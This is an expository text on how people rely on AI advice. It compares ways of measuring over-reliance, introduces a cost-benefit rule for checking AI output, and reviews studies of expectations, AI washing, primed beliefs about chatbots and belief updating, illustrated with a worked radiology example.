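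The traditional view leaves out the decision a person makes before seeing the advice. A wrong final decision counts as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and as under-reliance if the advice was right, and every right final decision counts as appropriate. The share of appropriate decisions is therefore the person's final accuracy. If a radiologist would have missed a tumour without her software, and the software misses it too, this view counts her miss as over-reliance, even though the software may not have affected her decision.

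The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, counts only the four combinations in which the person and the AI initially disagree. The dominance view comes from Cabitza and colleagues, who wanted to measure how much a technology influences its users and whether that influence helps or harms them. One of its labels, "beneficial over-reliance", is a contradiction in the usual sense of "over-reliance". In these labels, the adjective describes whether the final decision was right and the noun describes what the person did, so "over-reliance" means only that the person gave up their own answer for the AI's.

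Ten of the 22 studies use the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The traditional view is more common in the earlier studies because the appropriateness view dates only from 2023. Readers comparing two experiments on "over-reliance" therefore have to check what counts as over-reliance in each.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two fractions.

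- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) concerns the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) concerns the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept her own answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who scores 1 on both follows the AI whenever it would correct her and never when it would mislead her. Schemmer and colleagues expect that nobody will achieve this in practice, partly because people have no basis for detecting random errors.

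They leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. If the person keeps the shared answer, an observer can't tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself, and if she abandons it, she hasn't relied on either. They also have an ethical reason for recording the person's first decision, since it matters whether the AI led a competent doctor into a mistake or she would have made it anyway.

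This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the fractions. The radiologist reads each of 100 scans by herself, sees the software's reading, and then decides.

| Who is right at first | Scans | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Keeps the shared answer | 60 |
| Only the radiologist | 10 | Switches to the software in 6 | 4 |
| Only the software | 20 | Switches to the software in 15 | 15 |
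| Neither | 10 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |

Her RAIR is 15/20, or 0.75, and her RSR is 4/10, or 0.40. She gets 79 scans right. She would have got 70 alone, 80 by always following the software, and 90 by always knowing which of them to believe. The calculation assumes, as Schemmer and colleagues do, that she never changes an answer that she and the software share. A real radiologist might look again and find a tumour that both had missed.

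The radiologist is much better off with the software than without it, but she would be slightly better off still if she stopped thinking about it. To beat the software, she has to gain more by keeping her own right answers than she loses by refusing its right answers. Schemmer and colleagues express this as an inequality:

RSR × (cases where only the person is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI is right)

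Here the left side is 0.40 × 10 = 4 and the right side is 0.25 × 20 = 5, so she finishes one scan behind the software. With an RSR of 0.60, she would have kept two more right answers and finished with 81. The inequality compares her only with the software. If she had been more accurate than the software, she would also have to beat her own unaided score, by gaining more from right switches than she lost from wrong ones.

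Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person using AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. By that standard, the radiologist's reliance is inappropriate. The standard is demanding, and whether she can meet it depends partly on the software, because nobody can outperform an AI that is right every time they disagree with it.

### What the numbers can hide

The same 100 scans give very different rates of over-reliance under different definitions. The software was wrong on 20 scans, and she ended with its wrong answer on 16 of them, so under the traditional definition she accepted 80% of the bad advice. But on ten of those 16, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. She started with the right answer on the other ten scans where the software was wrong, and switched to its wrong answer on six of them, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis instead divide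 the six wrong switches by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20%. All three rates are calculated correctly, but readers would learn very little from one reported without its definition.

Counts of how often people follow AI are even less informative. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *agreement fraction*, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The radiologist's final decision matches the software's on 91 of 100 scans, and she switches in 21 of 30 disagreements, or 70%. Neither figure depends on which of the software's answers were right.

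RAIR and RSR do take account of who was right, but people should read them together. Someone who never switches to the AI's answer has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and someone who always switches has the reverse. Someone who switches at random in 70% of disagreements will on average have a RAIR of 0.70 and an RSR of 0.30. Random switching gives scores that add up to about 1 however often the person switches, so someone who can tell good advice from bad should have a total clearly above 1. The radiologist's total is 1.15, only a little better than chance.

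This affects how to interpret the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the measures. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who got advice without explanations had a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But people who switched 30% of the time regardless of the quality of the advice would have almost the same scores, 0.30 and 0.70. A better interpretation is that participants mostly stuck to their first answers. Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, which also suggests that trust affected how often people switched more than how well they chose when to switch.

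A single score for appropriate reliance can hide how often people follow wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that the overall score rose by two to four percentage points when the AI gave explanations, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7% of the time with explanations, 40.0% without). The paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

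The two-step procedure may also change the behaviour it measures. People who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect this contributed to the low RAIR in their experiment. Outside the laboratory, radiologists often see the software's reading before they have formed a view, in which case there is no first decision to record.

### Judging by hindsight

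All these measures classify a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right, which the person couldn't know when deciding. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of scan, the radiologist is right 60% of the time, and nothing about the case looks unusual. She follows the software, and it is wrong. Under the traditional view, she has over-relied. Under the appropriateness view, she has also over-relied if her own first answer was right. Yet she made the better choice and should make it again on the next scan of that kind. Someone who ignored the software on a hunch and happened to be right would get credit under these measures, despite making a worse decision.

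Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposed grading people's strategy instead of the outcome, by asking whether the person or the AI had the better expected performance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this into a set of measures that compare the person with an ideal agent who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's advice. The agent also knows how likely each answer is to be right given this information, and always picks the likelier one, though it may still turn out to be wrong.

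Suppose that, in the earlier example, the 30 scans on which the radiologist and the software disagree are of two kinds that anyone can tell apart by looking. Eighteen are sharp, and the software is right on 16 of them. Twelve are blurred, and the software is right on only four. The ideal agent follows the software on the sharp scans and the radiologist's own reading on the blurred ones. She gets 16 sharp scans and 8 blurred ones right, which, with the 60 that the radiologist and the software both got right at first, makes 84.

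| How the decisions are made | Scans right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Perfect hindsight | 90 |
| The ideal agent | 84 |
| The ideal agent, if she has to follow the software as often as the radiologist does | 83 |
| Always following the software | 80 |
| The radiologist | 79 |

So 84 is the most anyone could expect to achieve with the information available, and it is unfair to blame the radiologist for not reaching 90. Even the ideal agent has a RAIR and an RSR of only 0.80. The hindsight measures count two cases of over-reliance and four of under-reliance against her, although she made no avoidable mistakes.

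Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. The appropriate level is the ideal agent's, which here is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The radiologist's is 21 out of 30, or 70%, so she over-relies. To find out how much this lowers her accuracy, they imagine an ideal agent who must also follow the software in 21 disagreements but can choose which. This agent would choose all 18 sharp scans and three of the blurred ones, and would expect to get 83 scans right.

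Of the radiologist's shortfall of five scans, one is *reliance loss*, from following the software too often, and four are *discrimination loss*, from following it on the wrong scans. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the ideal agent's advantage over the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI and never following it. That advantage is four scans here, so the reliance loss is 0.25 and the discrimination loss is 1. Telling the radiologist to trust the software a little less would help her little, because she needs to learn that it does badly on blurred scans.

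Separating how often the radiologist follows the software from when she follows it also resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in the conventional definition. She does worse than the software alone, which suggests that she relies on it too little. But she makes six mistakes by accepting wrong advice and only five by rejecting correct advice, which suggests that she relies on it too much.

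When Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, the distinction changed what the results seemed to mean. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, and suspected that explanations of the advice didn't help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal agent would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal agent would have gained almost nothing by considering their opinions. An experiment like that can't show whether people and AI do better together, however well the participants behave.

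The method requires researchers to estimate what the ideal agent would know, which is difficult when every case is different, as with written reviews. Guo and colleagues use two estimates. The first treats the recorded cases as the whole truth, so the agent in effect knows the answer to each unique case. This brings back the hindsight that the method was supposed to remove. The second groups similar cases together and probably understates what an ideal agent could do. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions hold under both estimates.

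The ideal agent also knows things that real users often don't. She knows that the software fails on blurred scans, but the hospital may never have told the radiologist. A large discrimination loss therefore doesn't prove that the radiologist was careless, and the best remedy may be for the company to publish separate error rates for sharp and blurred scans. Finally, the ideal agent can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's. The radiologist can do other things, such as order a second scan or ask a colleague, and these are often sensible when she only half believes the AI's advice.

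### When to check

People can often check advice before they act on it. Whether they should do so depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be, how good the check is, and how much time, effort or money it takes.

Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong and *H* the harm from acting on wrong advice. Someone who follows it without checking can expect to lose *p* × *H* on average. Now let *d* be the chance that a check would catch the error if there is one, and *c* the cost of checking. Someone who checks always pays *c*, and still suffers the harm when the advice is wrong and the check fails to reveal it. Her expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. Checking is the better choice when this is smaller than *p* × *H*, which simplifies to:

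*p* × *H* × *d* > *c*

A person should check an AI's output when the chance that it is wrong, times the harm the error would do, times the chance that checking would catch it, is greater than the burden of checking.

Suppose a streaming service recommends a film that a viewer has a 30% chance of disliking. She would pay €10 to avoid a spoiled evening, and if she were going to dislike the film, reading reviews would warn her half the time. Checking is then worth 0.30 × 10 × 0.5 = €1.50 to her. If she would rather pay €3 than spend a quarter of an hour reading reviews, she should just watch the film.

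The man with the blood-pressure tablets asks a chatbot what dose of a painkiller he can take. Suppose the chatbot gets such questions wrong 1% of the time, a wrong dose would do harm he would pay €50,000 to avoid, and reading the leaflet in the box would catch nine in ten errors. Checking is then worth 0.01 × 50,000 × 0.9 = €450, and it takes a few minutes of his time, worth say €1. He should read the leaflet, even though the chatbot's advice is thirty times less likely to be wrong than the film tip.

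Under the same rule, and with these numbers, he could skip the leaflet only if the chatbot's chance of error were below 1 in 45,000. To show that, a company would need about 135,000 error-free answers to questions like his, by the rule of three. So when a check takes little effort and wrong advice could be dangerous, almost no realistic track record would justify skipping the check.

People already seem to follow this rule roughly. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when the right answer mattered more to them, for example with an email to a boss rather than a judgment about the mood of a tweet.

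Some of these quantities are easy to get wrong. The chance of error has to be specific to the case, so if the man has kidney disease and didn't mention it, 1% is far too low. The chance of catching an error depends on the check being independent. If he asks the same chatbot again, it may well repeat its mistake, and the second answer will make him more confident without making him safer. A check by someone with poor judgement can also overturn good advice, and that harm should be counted against checking. Most importantly, the harm from an error has to include harm to other people. If a hospital counts its radiologists' time but not its patients' injuries, checking will hardly ever seem worthwhile.

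The rule supports the objection to hindsight, because following it sometimes means accepting advice that turns out to be wrong. The viewer who watches a bad film was not wrong to rely on the recommendation. But the man who takes the right dose without reading the leaflet relied on advice inappropriately, even though he came to no harm and every measure based on outcomes would count his decision as a success.

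### What accuracy leaves out

These measures work only when there is a right answer to compare decisions with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice often has no right answer, as when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband. Nobody could place her decision in any of the table's eight rows. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that over-reliance is harder to detect in such cases and may matter more, because uncritical agreement can shape a person's wellbeing and identity. They also note that a chatbot's answer can be partly right, which a count of right and wrong answers doesn't capture.

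Even when a decision has a right answer, the person making it may owe others more than getting it right. Imagine a loan officer whose RAIR and RSR are both 1. She changes her decision to match the bank's system exactly when doing so corrects a mistake, but when an applicant asks why she refused him, she can say only that the system rated him a poor risk. If that rating relied on a pattern that stands in for his race, her refusal breaches the duty that Grant and his co-authors describe. It still counts as a success on every one of these measures if he would in fact have defaulted. She also may not have examined the rating closely if she was already inclined to refuse him. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research in which agreement with an AI's conclusion could reduce people's scrutiny of its reasoning. RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the person's initial judgment matches the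 AI's.

Accuracy also doesn't determine who can answer for a decision. The radiologist in the example got 79 scans right by reading every one. A colleague who approved the software's readings without looking at the images would have got 80 right, so his patients would do slightly better if the figures are sound. But the hospital has told them that a doctor read their scans, and he can't explain or defend a judgement he never made. A hospital that thinks the extra correct reading is worth it could let the software read the scans alone, tell patients so, and take responsibility for the errors.

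Relying on a machine can also erode a person's skills over time. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular case, from *over-dependence*, a habit of letting the machine replace one's own thinking. Either can occur without the other, so a person who only ever follows correct advice may still forget how to do the work. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that this is sometimes harmless, as when people who use calculators get slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. They worry more about chatbots, which are less reliable and can take over reading, writing and judgement all at once.

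Lost skill eventually reduces accuracy too. In the example, there were ten scans that only the radiologist read correctly. If she lost the ability to read those ten, the best possible result for her and the software together would fall from 90 to 80, no better than the software alone. She would also be worse at catching its mistakes, so the *d* in the rule for checking would fall. Raees and Papangelis found that studies rarely measure loss of skill and mostly observe people in one-off sessions, which are too short for it to appear. A hospital could look for lost skill by having its radiologists read a sample of scans without the software every year and comparing the results across years.

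## What people expect before they use a system

The rule for checking advice depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong. Someone opening a chatbot for the first time can't estimate this from experience, but she usually has some expectations of the chatbot anyway.

Before using a system, people may have expectations about its accuracy, as when a radiologist assumes that new software will read nine scans in ten correctly. They may also expect certain kinds of error, such as false alarms but few missed tumours. With chatbots, they may have expectations about motives too, and a user may think that a chatbot means well but is often wrong. All of these are predictive expectations, though a user who believes that a chatbot cares about her may also come to feel that it owes her something.

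### Attitudes people bring with them

Some people are more willing than others to trust any AI system, whatever they are told about it. Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, compared this general attitude with the effect of a short text. Each of 280 Italians read a history of AI, a technical account of what AI can do, or a recipe for tiramisu, then rated six imaginary AI systems on a seven-point scale. Medicine, insurance and personal relationships each had one system that recommended something and one that generated something.

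People who had read about AI did not differ significantly in their trust of the systems from people who had read about dessert (p = 0.20). People's general attitude to AI predicted their trust (a regression coefficient of 0.50), as did the field in which the system worked. They trusted insurance systems most, then medical ones, and rated relationship systems below the middle of the scale. They also trusted systems that recommend more than systems that generate. Guidi and colleagues had predicted the opposite because of the excitement about generative AI, and they attribute the result to people's years of experience with recommendations from streaming services.

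The experiment was better at detecting differences between fields than between texts, because each person rated every field but read only one text. It used only one task of each type per field, so the low ratings for relationships may partly reflect the particular tasks. Still, the field had a very large effect, which suggests that asking people how much they trust "AI" in general leaves out most of what matters to them.

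The influence of fiction and news is harder to judge. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys in which fear of AI's disruptive effects outweighed excitement among the British public, and a suggestion that science fiction helped cause the imbalance. This is hard to test in an experiment because people have been absorbing stories about robots since childhood. The weak effect of one page of text in the Italian experiment could mean that years of such stories have already fixed people's attitudes, but it could equally mean that stories matter little.

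### What the word "AI" promises

Sellers have an interest in labeling their products as AI. Some computer mice sold as "AI-assisted" just have a button that opens a chatbot, and critics call this kind of exaggeration *AI washing*. Researchers study its effects much as doctors study placebos, by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble words online. In their second experiment, which analyzed data from 75 people, each person did 40 puzzles without help and 40 while an AI supposedly watched their face through the webcam and adjusted the difficulty. Participants expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, a small to medium effect (d = 0.32, or about a third of a standard deviation). They actually solved about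 24 either way, so on average their predictions were accurate for the sham AI condition but too low for the puzzles they did without help. Afterwards they still believed they had done better with the AI.

In an earlier experiment with 255 people, the webcam story did not significantly raise expectations, but a simpler story did. In the simpler story, the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. People given this story could have noticed that this wasn't happening, but they rated the puzzles as better adapted than did people who had been promised no adaptation.

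Kloft and colleagues tried to lower expectations instead. They told half of the 64 people in a laboratory experiment that an AI system was unreliable and risky, and that it had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. The other half read that it was reliable and improved performance. Participants had to recognise letters that flashed up on a screen. Both groups expected more correct answers with the AI on than off, and the description made no reliable difference to their expectations. Averaged across estimates made before and after the task, participants put their scores at 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without (d = 0.53).

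Some participants might not have read the warning properly, so Kloft and colleagues repeated the first part of the experiment online with 90 people, all of whom got the warning. Those who could continue without understanding it expected to get about 20 more answers right with the AI. Those who first had to answer every question about the warning correctly expected almost no increase. They still expected to be somewhat faster and do better overall with the AI, even though they had just shown that they understood the warning that it would make them worse.

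In the most recent of these studies, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The researchers presented it as a plain mouse, as one with predictive AI, and as one that also read the user's body signals through a sensor, in an order that varied from person to person. They staged a small fault during set-up to make the story convincing. The students expected to do better with both "AI" mice, but their speed, accuracy, and ratings of the mouse's usability and the task's difficulty didn't change. With 28 students, the study could detect only medium or larger effects, so it may have missed a slight benefit.

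Together, these experiments give good evidence that the promise of AI raises expectations, but little evidence that it changes performance. In Kloft and colleagues' laboratory, people responded 7 milliseconds faster when they thought the AI was on, a difference that would rarely matter. Part of the rise in expectations may have come from participants giving the answer they thought was wanted, because the experimenters described a clever system and then immediately asked them how well they would do with it. But this can't explain why people who read the negative description were optimistic too.

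Higher expectations needn't lead to more reliance either. Von Felten and colleagues summarise research by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed what people thought of it but not how far they followed its advice. Langer and colleagues found that people considered the same system more complex and competent when it was called "AI" than a "computer", but in some contexts they also considered it less fair and trusted it less.

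### Told that a chatbot cares

A chatbot's replies depend partly on what the user writes, so users who expect it to have certain motives can prompt replies that seem to confirm them. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested this with a chatbot for mental-health support. They divided 310 people into three groups and told one that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and the third that it would try to manipulate them. Half of each group talked to a system based on GPT-3, a large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Among people using the same system, only the description differed.

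According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the first group came to believe that the chatbot was caring and 79% of the second believed it was neutral, but only 44% of the third believed it was malicious. People in the first group also rated its advice more highly, so their belief about its motives had affected their view of its competence.

The conversations also changed. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so warm messages tend to produce warm replies, which the user can take as proof that it cares. People who expected manipulation wrote more negatively and got more negative replies. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call this a feedback loop, and the difference in tone grew as the conversations went on. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, whose fixed rules make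 its answers less sensitive to a user's tone. GPT-3's much greater fluency may also have made claims about its motives easier to believe, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of fluency.

Because of this loop, a user can't find out whether a chatbot means well just by talking to it. The radiologist doesn't have this problem, since her opinion of the software doesn't affect how it reads a scan.

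These results may differ from those from Italy, where a text about AI changed nothing, because the Italian texts were about AI in general and the participants only imagined using the systems. Pataranutaporn and colleagues described the motives of a particular chatbot to people who then talked to it for about half an hour. A description seems to matter more when it concerns the system in front of the user, and when the user's behavior can make it appear true. The experiment covered only one short session with a model that companies have long since replaced. Developers now train chatbots to stay polite with hostile users, which might weaken the negative half of the loop, though training them to be agreeable could strengthen the positive half.

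### Expecting three quarters and getting half

Expectations about accuracy are easier to study because researchers can compare them with the truth. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted requests for meetings. In early tests, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time. They then set its accuracy at 50%, so that it would disappoint most users, and tried three ways of preparing people for it. The first was a dial showing 50%, and the second was a set of example sentences with the assistant's classification of each, including a doubtful one. The third was a slider that let people choose between fewer detections, with some requests missed, and more detections, with some false alarms.

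In a first study, with 116 people in the analysis, those who had seen the dial expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% among those who hadn't. Their expectations were lower but still above the true figure, which they had read moments earlier. The examples made people feel they understood the assistant better (5.9 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale), though nobody tested whether they did.

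The second study, with 325 people, shows why the kind of error matters. Everyone handled 20 emails with an assistant that was wrong about ten of them. One version raised eight false alarms and missed two meeting requests, and the other did the reverse. People estimated the accuracy of the version with more false alarms at 71% and that of the other at 58%, and they were more willing to accept the first. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer the version with fewer false alarms, as designers commonly assume. A user can ignore a false alarm at a glance, but after a missed request she has to find the meeting and enter it by hand. The comparison would be different in cancer screening, where a false alarm may lead to a biopsy.

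Preparing people raised their acceptance only of the version that missed many requests, from an average of 4.6 to 5.2 out of 7. That makes sense if preparation softens disappointment, since users of the other version weren't very disappointed. But it didn't help people handle the emails faster or more accurately. The slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, even though the researchers had already assigned each person a version at random. The feeling of control therefore seems to have been enough to raise acceptance, and a company could use the same method to make customers content with a poor product.

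### The belief that machines don't err

Kocielnik and colleagues, citing earlier research by Mary Dzindolet and others, write that most users don't expect software to make mistakes. Dzindolet's group called an extreme version of this expectation the *perfect automation schema*, the belief that machines are almost perfectly reliable. It probably has some basis in experience. A pocket calculator gives the right answer every time, and a single wrong answer would be a good reason to throw it away.

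This belief makes people lose a lot of trust after a first error, because they take the error as a sign that the system is faulty. Suppose one radiologist is 90% sure that her new software is perfect and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is faulty and misreads half of all scans. A colleague believes that it works as intended and misreads 5% of scans. Both expect the same error rate, since 10% of 50% is 5%. When the software misreads a scan, the colleague has little reason to change her estimate. The first radiologist can no longer believe that the software is perfect, so she concludes that it is faulty, and the error rate she expects jumps from 5% to 50%.

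The example suggests that thinking highly of a machine does less damage than believing it must be either perfect or useless. Stephanie Merritt and colleagues reported something similar in 2015. They measured high expectations of automation separately from all-or-none thinking about it, and found that only all-or-none thinking was associated with a larger loss of trust after errors.

Many people don't hold this all-or-none belief about AI. Those who expected 75% accuracy from the email assistant were too optimistic, but they still expected it to be wrong a quarter of the time. The DBTA panel's figure of 99.999% may describe what people expect of brakes and calculators better than what they expect of software that reads emails. All-or-none thinking fits large language models particularly badly, because a working chatbot can explain a drug interaction correctly and invent a reference in the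 next sentence.

### What surveys of trust can show

In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported how adults in 25 countries felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Pew asked about AI's place in society, so someone worried about jobs or surveillance could answer "more concerned" and still expect a chatbot to be right about painkillers. This may be why participants in lab studies expect AI to improve their scores even in countries where many people worry about it.

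A survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, also published in 2025, dealt more directly with reliance. Of the more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries, 66% used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it. If both figures describe the same people, at least 20% used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. These answers are consistent, since people can rely on a tool without trusting it.

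A large survey with consistent wording can show how attitudes differ between countries or change from year to year, but not whether people follow advice when they should. A respondent who says she trusts AI may be thinking of film recommendations or of cancer scans, and judging by the Italian ratings, her answer would probably depend heavily on which. Even in experiments, where researchers can ask about one particular system, people's ratings of their own reliance only loosely match their behaviour. A survey also can't show whether people in a country trust AI too much, because that depends on how good the systems are at the tasks they use them for.

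### Promising less

If high expectations lead to disappointment, a company might do better to describe its system modestly. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing two theories from psychology. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so a flattering description should improve their opinion of a system. The same description should lower their opinion according to contrast theory, because people judge a system by the gap between what they expected and what they got.

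Researchers told 140 people that a travel-booking chatbot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, or gave them no description. The "chatbot" was in fact one of five customer-service workers, who didn't know which description the participant had seen. Another 80 people read the descriptions without using the chatbot and rated how willing they would be to try it. All ratings below are averages on five-point scales.

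| | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use after trying it | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to try it at all (separate group) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

Contrast theory fit the results for competence better. People who expected little were pleasantly surprised and wanted to keep using the chatbot, but hardly anyone wanted to try a travel-agent chatbot modelled on a toddler. The description explained more of the variation in willingness to try the chatbot (about 34%) than in willingness to keep using it (12%). Warm descriptions made people both keener to try the chatbot and more willing to cooperate with it.

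A second experiment with 120 people suggests that describing a system a little modestly gains little. It described the chatbot in five ways, from toddler to trained professional, and only "toddler" produced a clear advantage. People who expected a "recent graduate" were about as willing to continue as those who expected a professional (3.45 and 3.35). The design also favoured low promises, because a competent human did the chatbot's work and could easily exceed them, whereas a chatbot as limited as a toddler would not have pleasantly surprised its users.

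Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people by describing a chatbot as competent, then lowering their expectations once they have started, for example by having the chatbot mention that it is still learning. This is a sensible compromise for a company that wants customers, but it is ethically doubtful because the company would be attracting them with a promise it doesn't believe. Someone who asks a single question about blood-pressure tablets may also leave before the chatbot lowers their expectations.

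Deliberately promising too little isn't clearly better, because it is also untrue and can keep people away from a system that would help them. The harm is small if there is a pharmacist nearby and much larger if the alternative is no advice at all. Cautious sellers also face the problem that people seem to discount bad news about AI. Most of those who heard that a chatbot was malicious didn't believe it, and people who saw a figure of 50% expected 68%. Stating 30% to correct for this would mislead some customers, who would take the figure literally, and would give the others good reason to ignore the next warning once they discovered the trick.

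The rule for checking suggests a way around much of this. An expectation somewhat too high or too low does no harm unless it changes what the person should do. On the earlier figures, the man should read the leaflet whether he thinks the chatbot is wrong 1% or 5% of the time, so the most important thing to tell him is to read it. A company can do that without making its chatbot sound worse than it is, and it can publish the true error rate for anyone who wants to know.

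## How experience changes expectations

After using a system for a while, people can judge it by which of its answers turned out right or wrong, and not only by what others told them. In simple cases, researchers can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much this experience should change users' expectations, then compare that with how much their expectations actually change.

### The ideal user

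An ideal user follows Bayes' rule, a theorem about how much new evidence should change a belief. If each answer is either right or wrong and the system's accuracy stays the same, the user can treat her starting belief as if it were a small track record.

A radiologist who expects new software to be right 80% of the time might hold that belief about as firmly as if she had already seen ten readings, eight right and two wrong. She then watches the software read ten scans, and it gets only five right. Adding the real readings to the imaginary ones gives 13 right and 7 wrong, so she should now expect 65%. In general, if her starting belief is worth *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and she then sees *s* right and *f* wrong:

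new estimate = (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*)

Statisticians call this the Beta-Binomial model. Her estimate stays above 50% because ten scans are few and her earlier belief still counts. If that belief had carried as much weight as 100 readings, the same ten scans would have lowered her estimate only to 77%.

Someone who starts where the radiologist did but moves only half as far stops at 72.5%. Psychologists call this kind of under-reaction *conservatism*.

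### Half the ideal rate

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared 240 American adults with this ideal. Each person worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, so these figures are not estimates of what current systems can do.

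Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 rounds in all. In each round, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

To calculate the ideal change, Biswas and colleagues also needed to know how firmly people held their starting beliefs. So they asked what each person would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. If someone whose estimate is 80% says that one mistake would lower it to about 73%, she holds it as firmly as if she had seen ten answers, whereas a drop to 40% would imply she had seen only one.

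People changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (0.52 of the ideal step). Looser rules about which answers to include gave similar results, between 0.47 and 0.49. The calculation relies on what people said about hypothetical mistakes, and many of those answers made little sense, so the strictest check left only 3,430 changes of belief to analyse. Errors in estimating the ideal step tend to make people look slower than they are, so the true figure may be somewhat above half. But decades of research on other subjects also found that people change their minds too slowly, which makes the general result easier to believe.

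### From one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues also found that, on average, people carried over some of their expectations when they gave the same assistant a new kind of task. People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method.

Some of this link may have nothing to do with experience, because a person who trusts machines in general will probably be optimistic at the end of one task and the start of the next, even if she has learned nothing in between. Each additional point on a five-point questionnaire about trust in automation went with a starting estimate 8.4 points higher. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with herself, the carry-over from one task to the next shrank to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer statistically significant.

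That check probably errs in the other direction and can hide real carry-over. Each person changed tasks only twice. Someone who happened to begin the second task in an optimistic mood would tend to end it with a high estimate too, which would make her starting estimate on the third task look low by comparison.

The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because chance decided how accurate an assistant people had just seen. Each additional point of actual accuracy on one task raised the starting estimate for the next by 0.088 points, so people who had just watched the AI get 90% right began about 5 points higher than people who had just watched it get 30% right. Experience on one task seems to affect expectations on the next, but less than the headline figure suggests. However, the 30% assistant always did grammar and the 90% assistant always did pictures, so the kind of task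 may also have affected expectations.

Biswas and colleagues treat a completely fresh start as the rational standard, which seems too strict. The same company built the assistant's abilities in all three areas, so a user who knows nothing else about its travel advice can reasonably take its performance on grammar as weak evidence. An ideal user would carry over some of her belief but be ready to change it quickly. The participants' mistake may instead have been changing their beliefs slowly once they had evidence about the new task.

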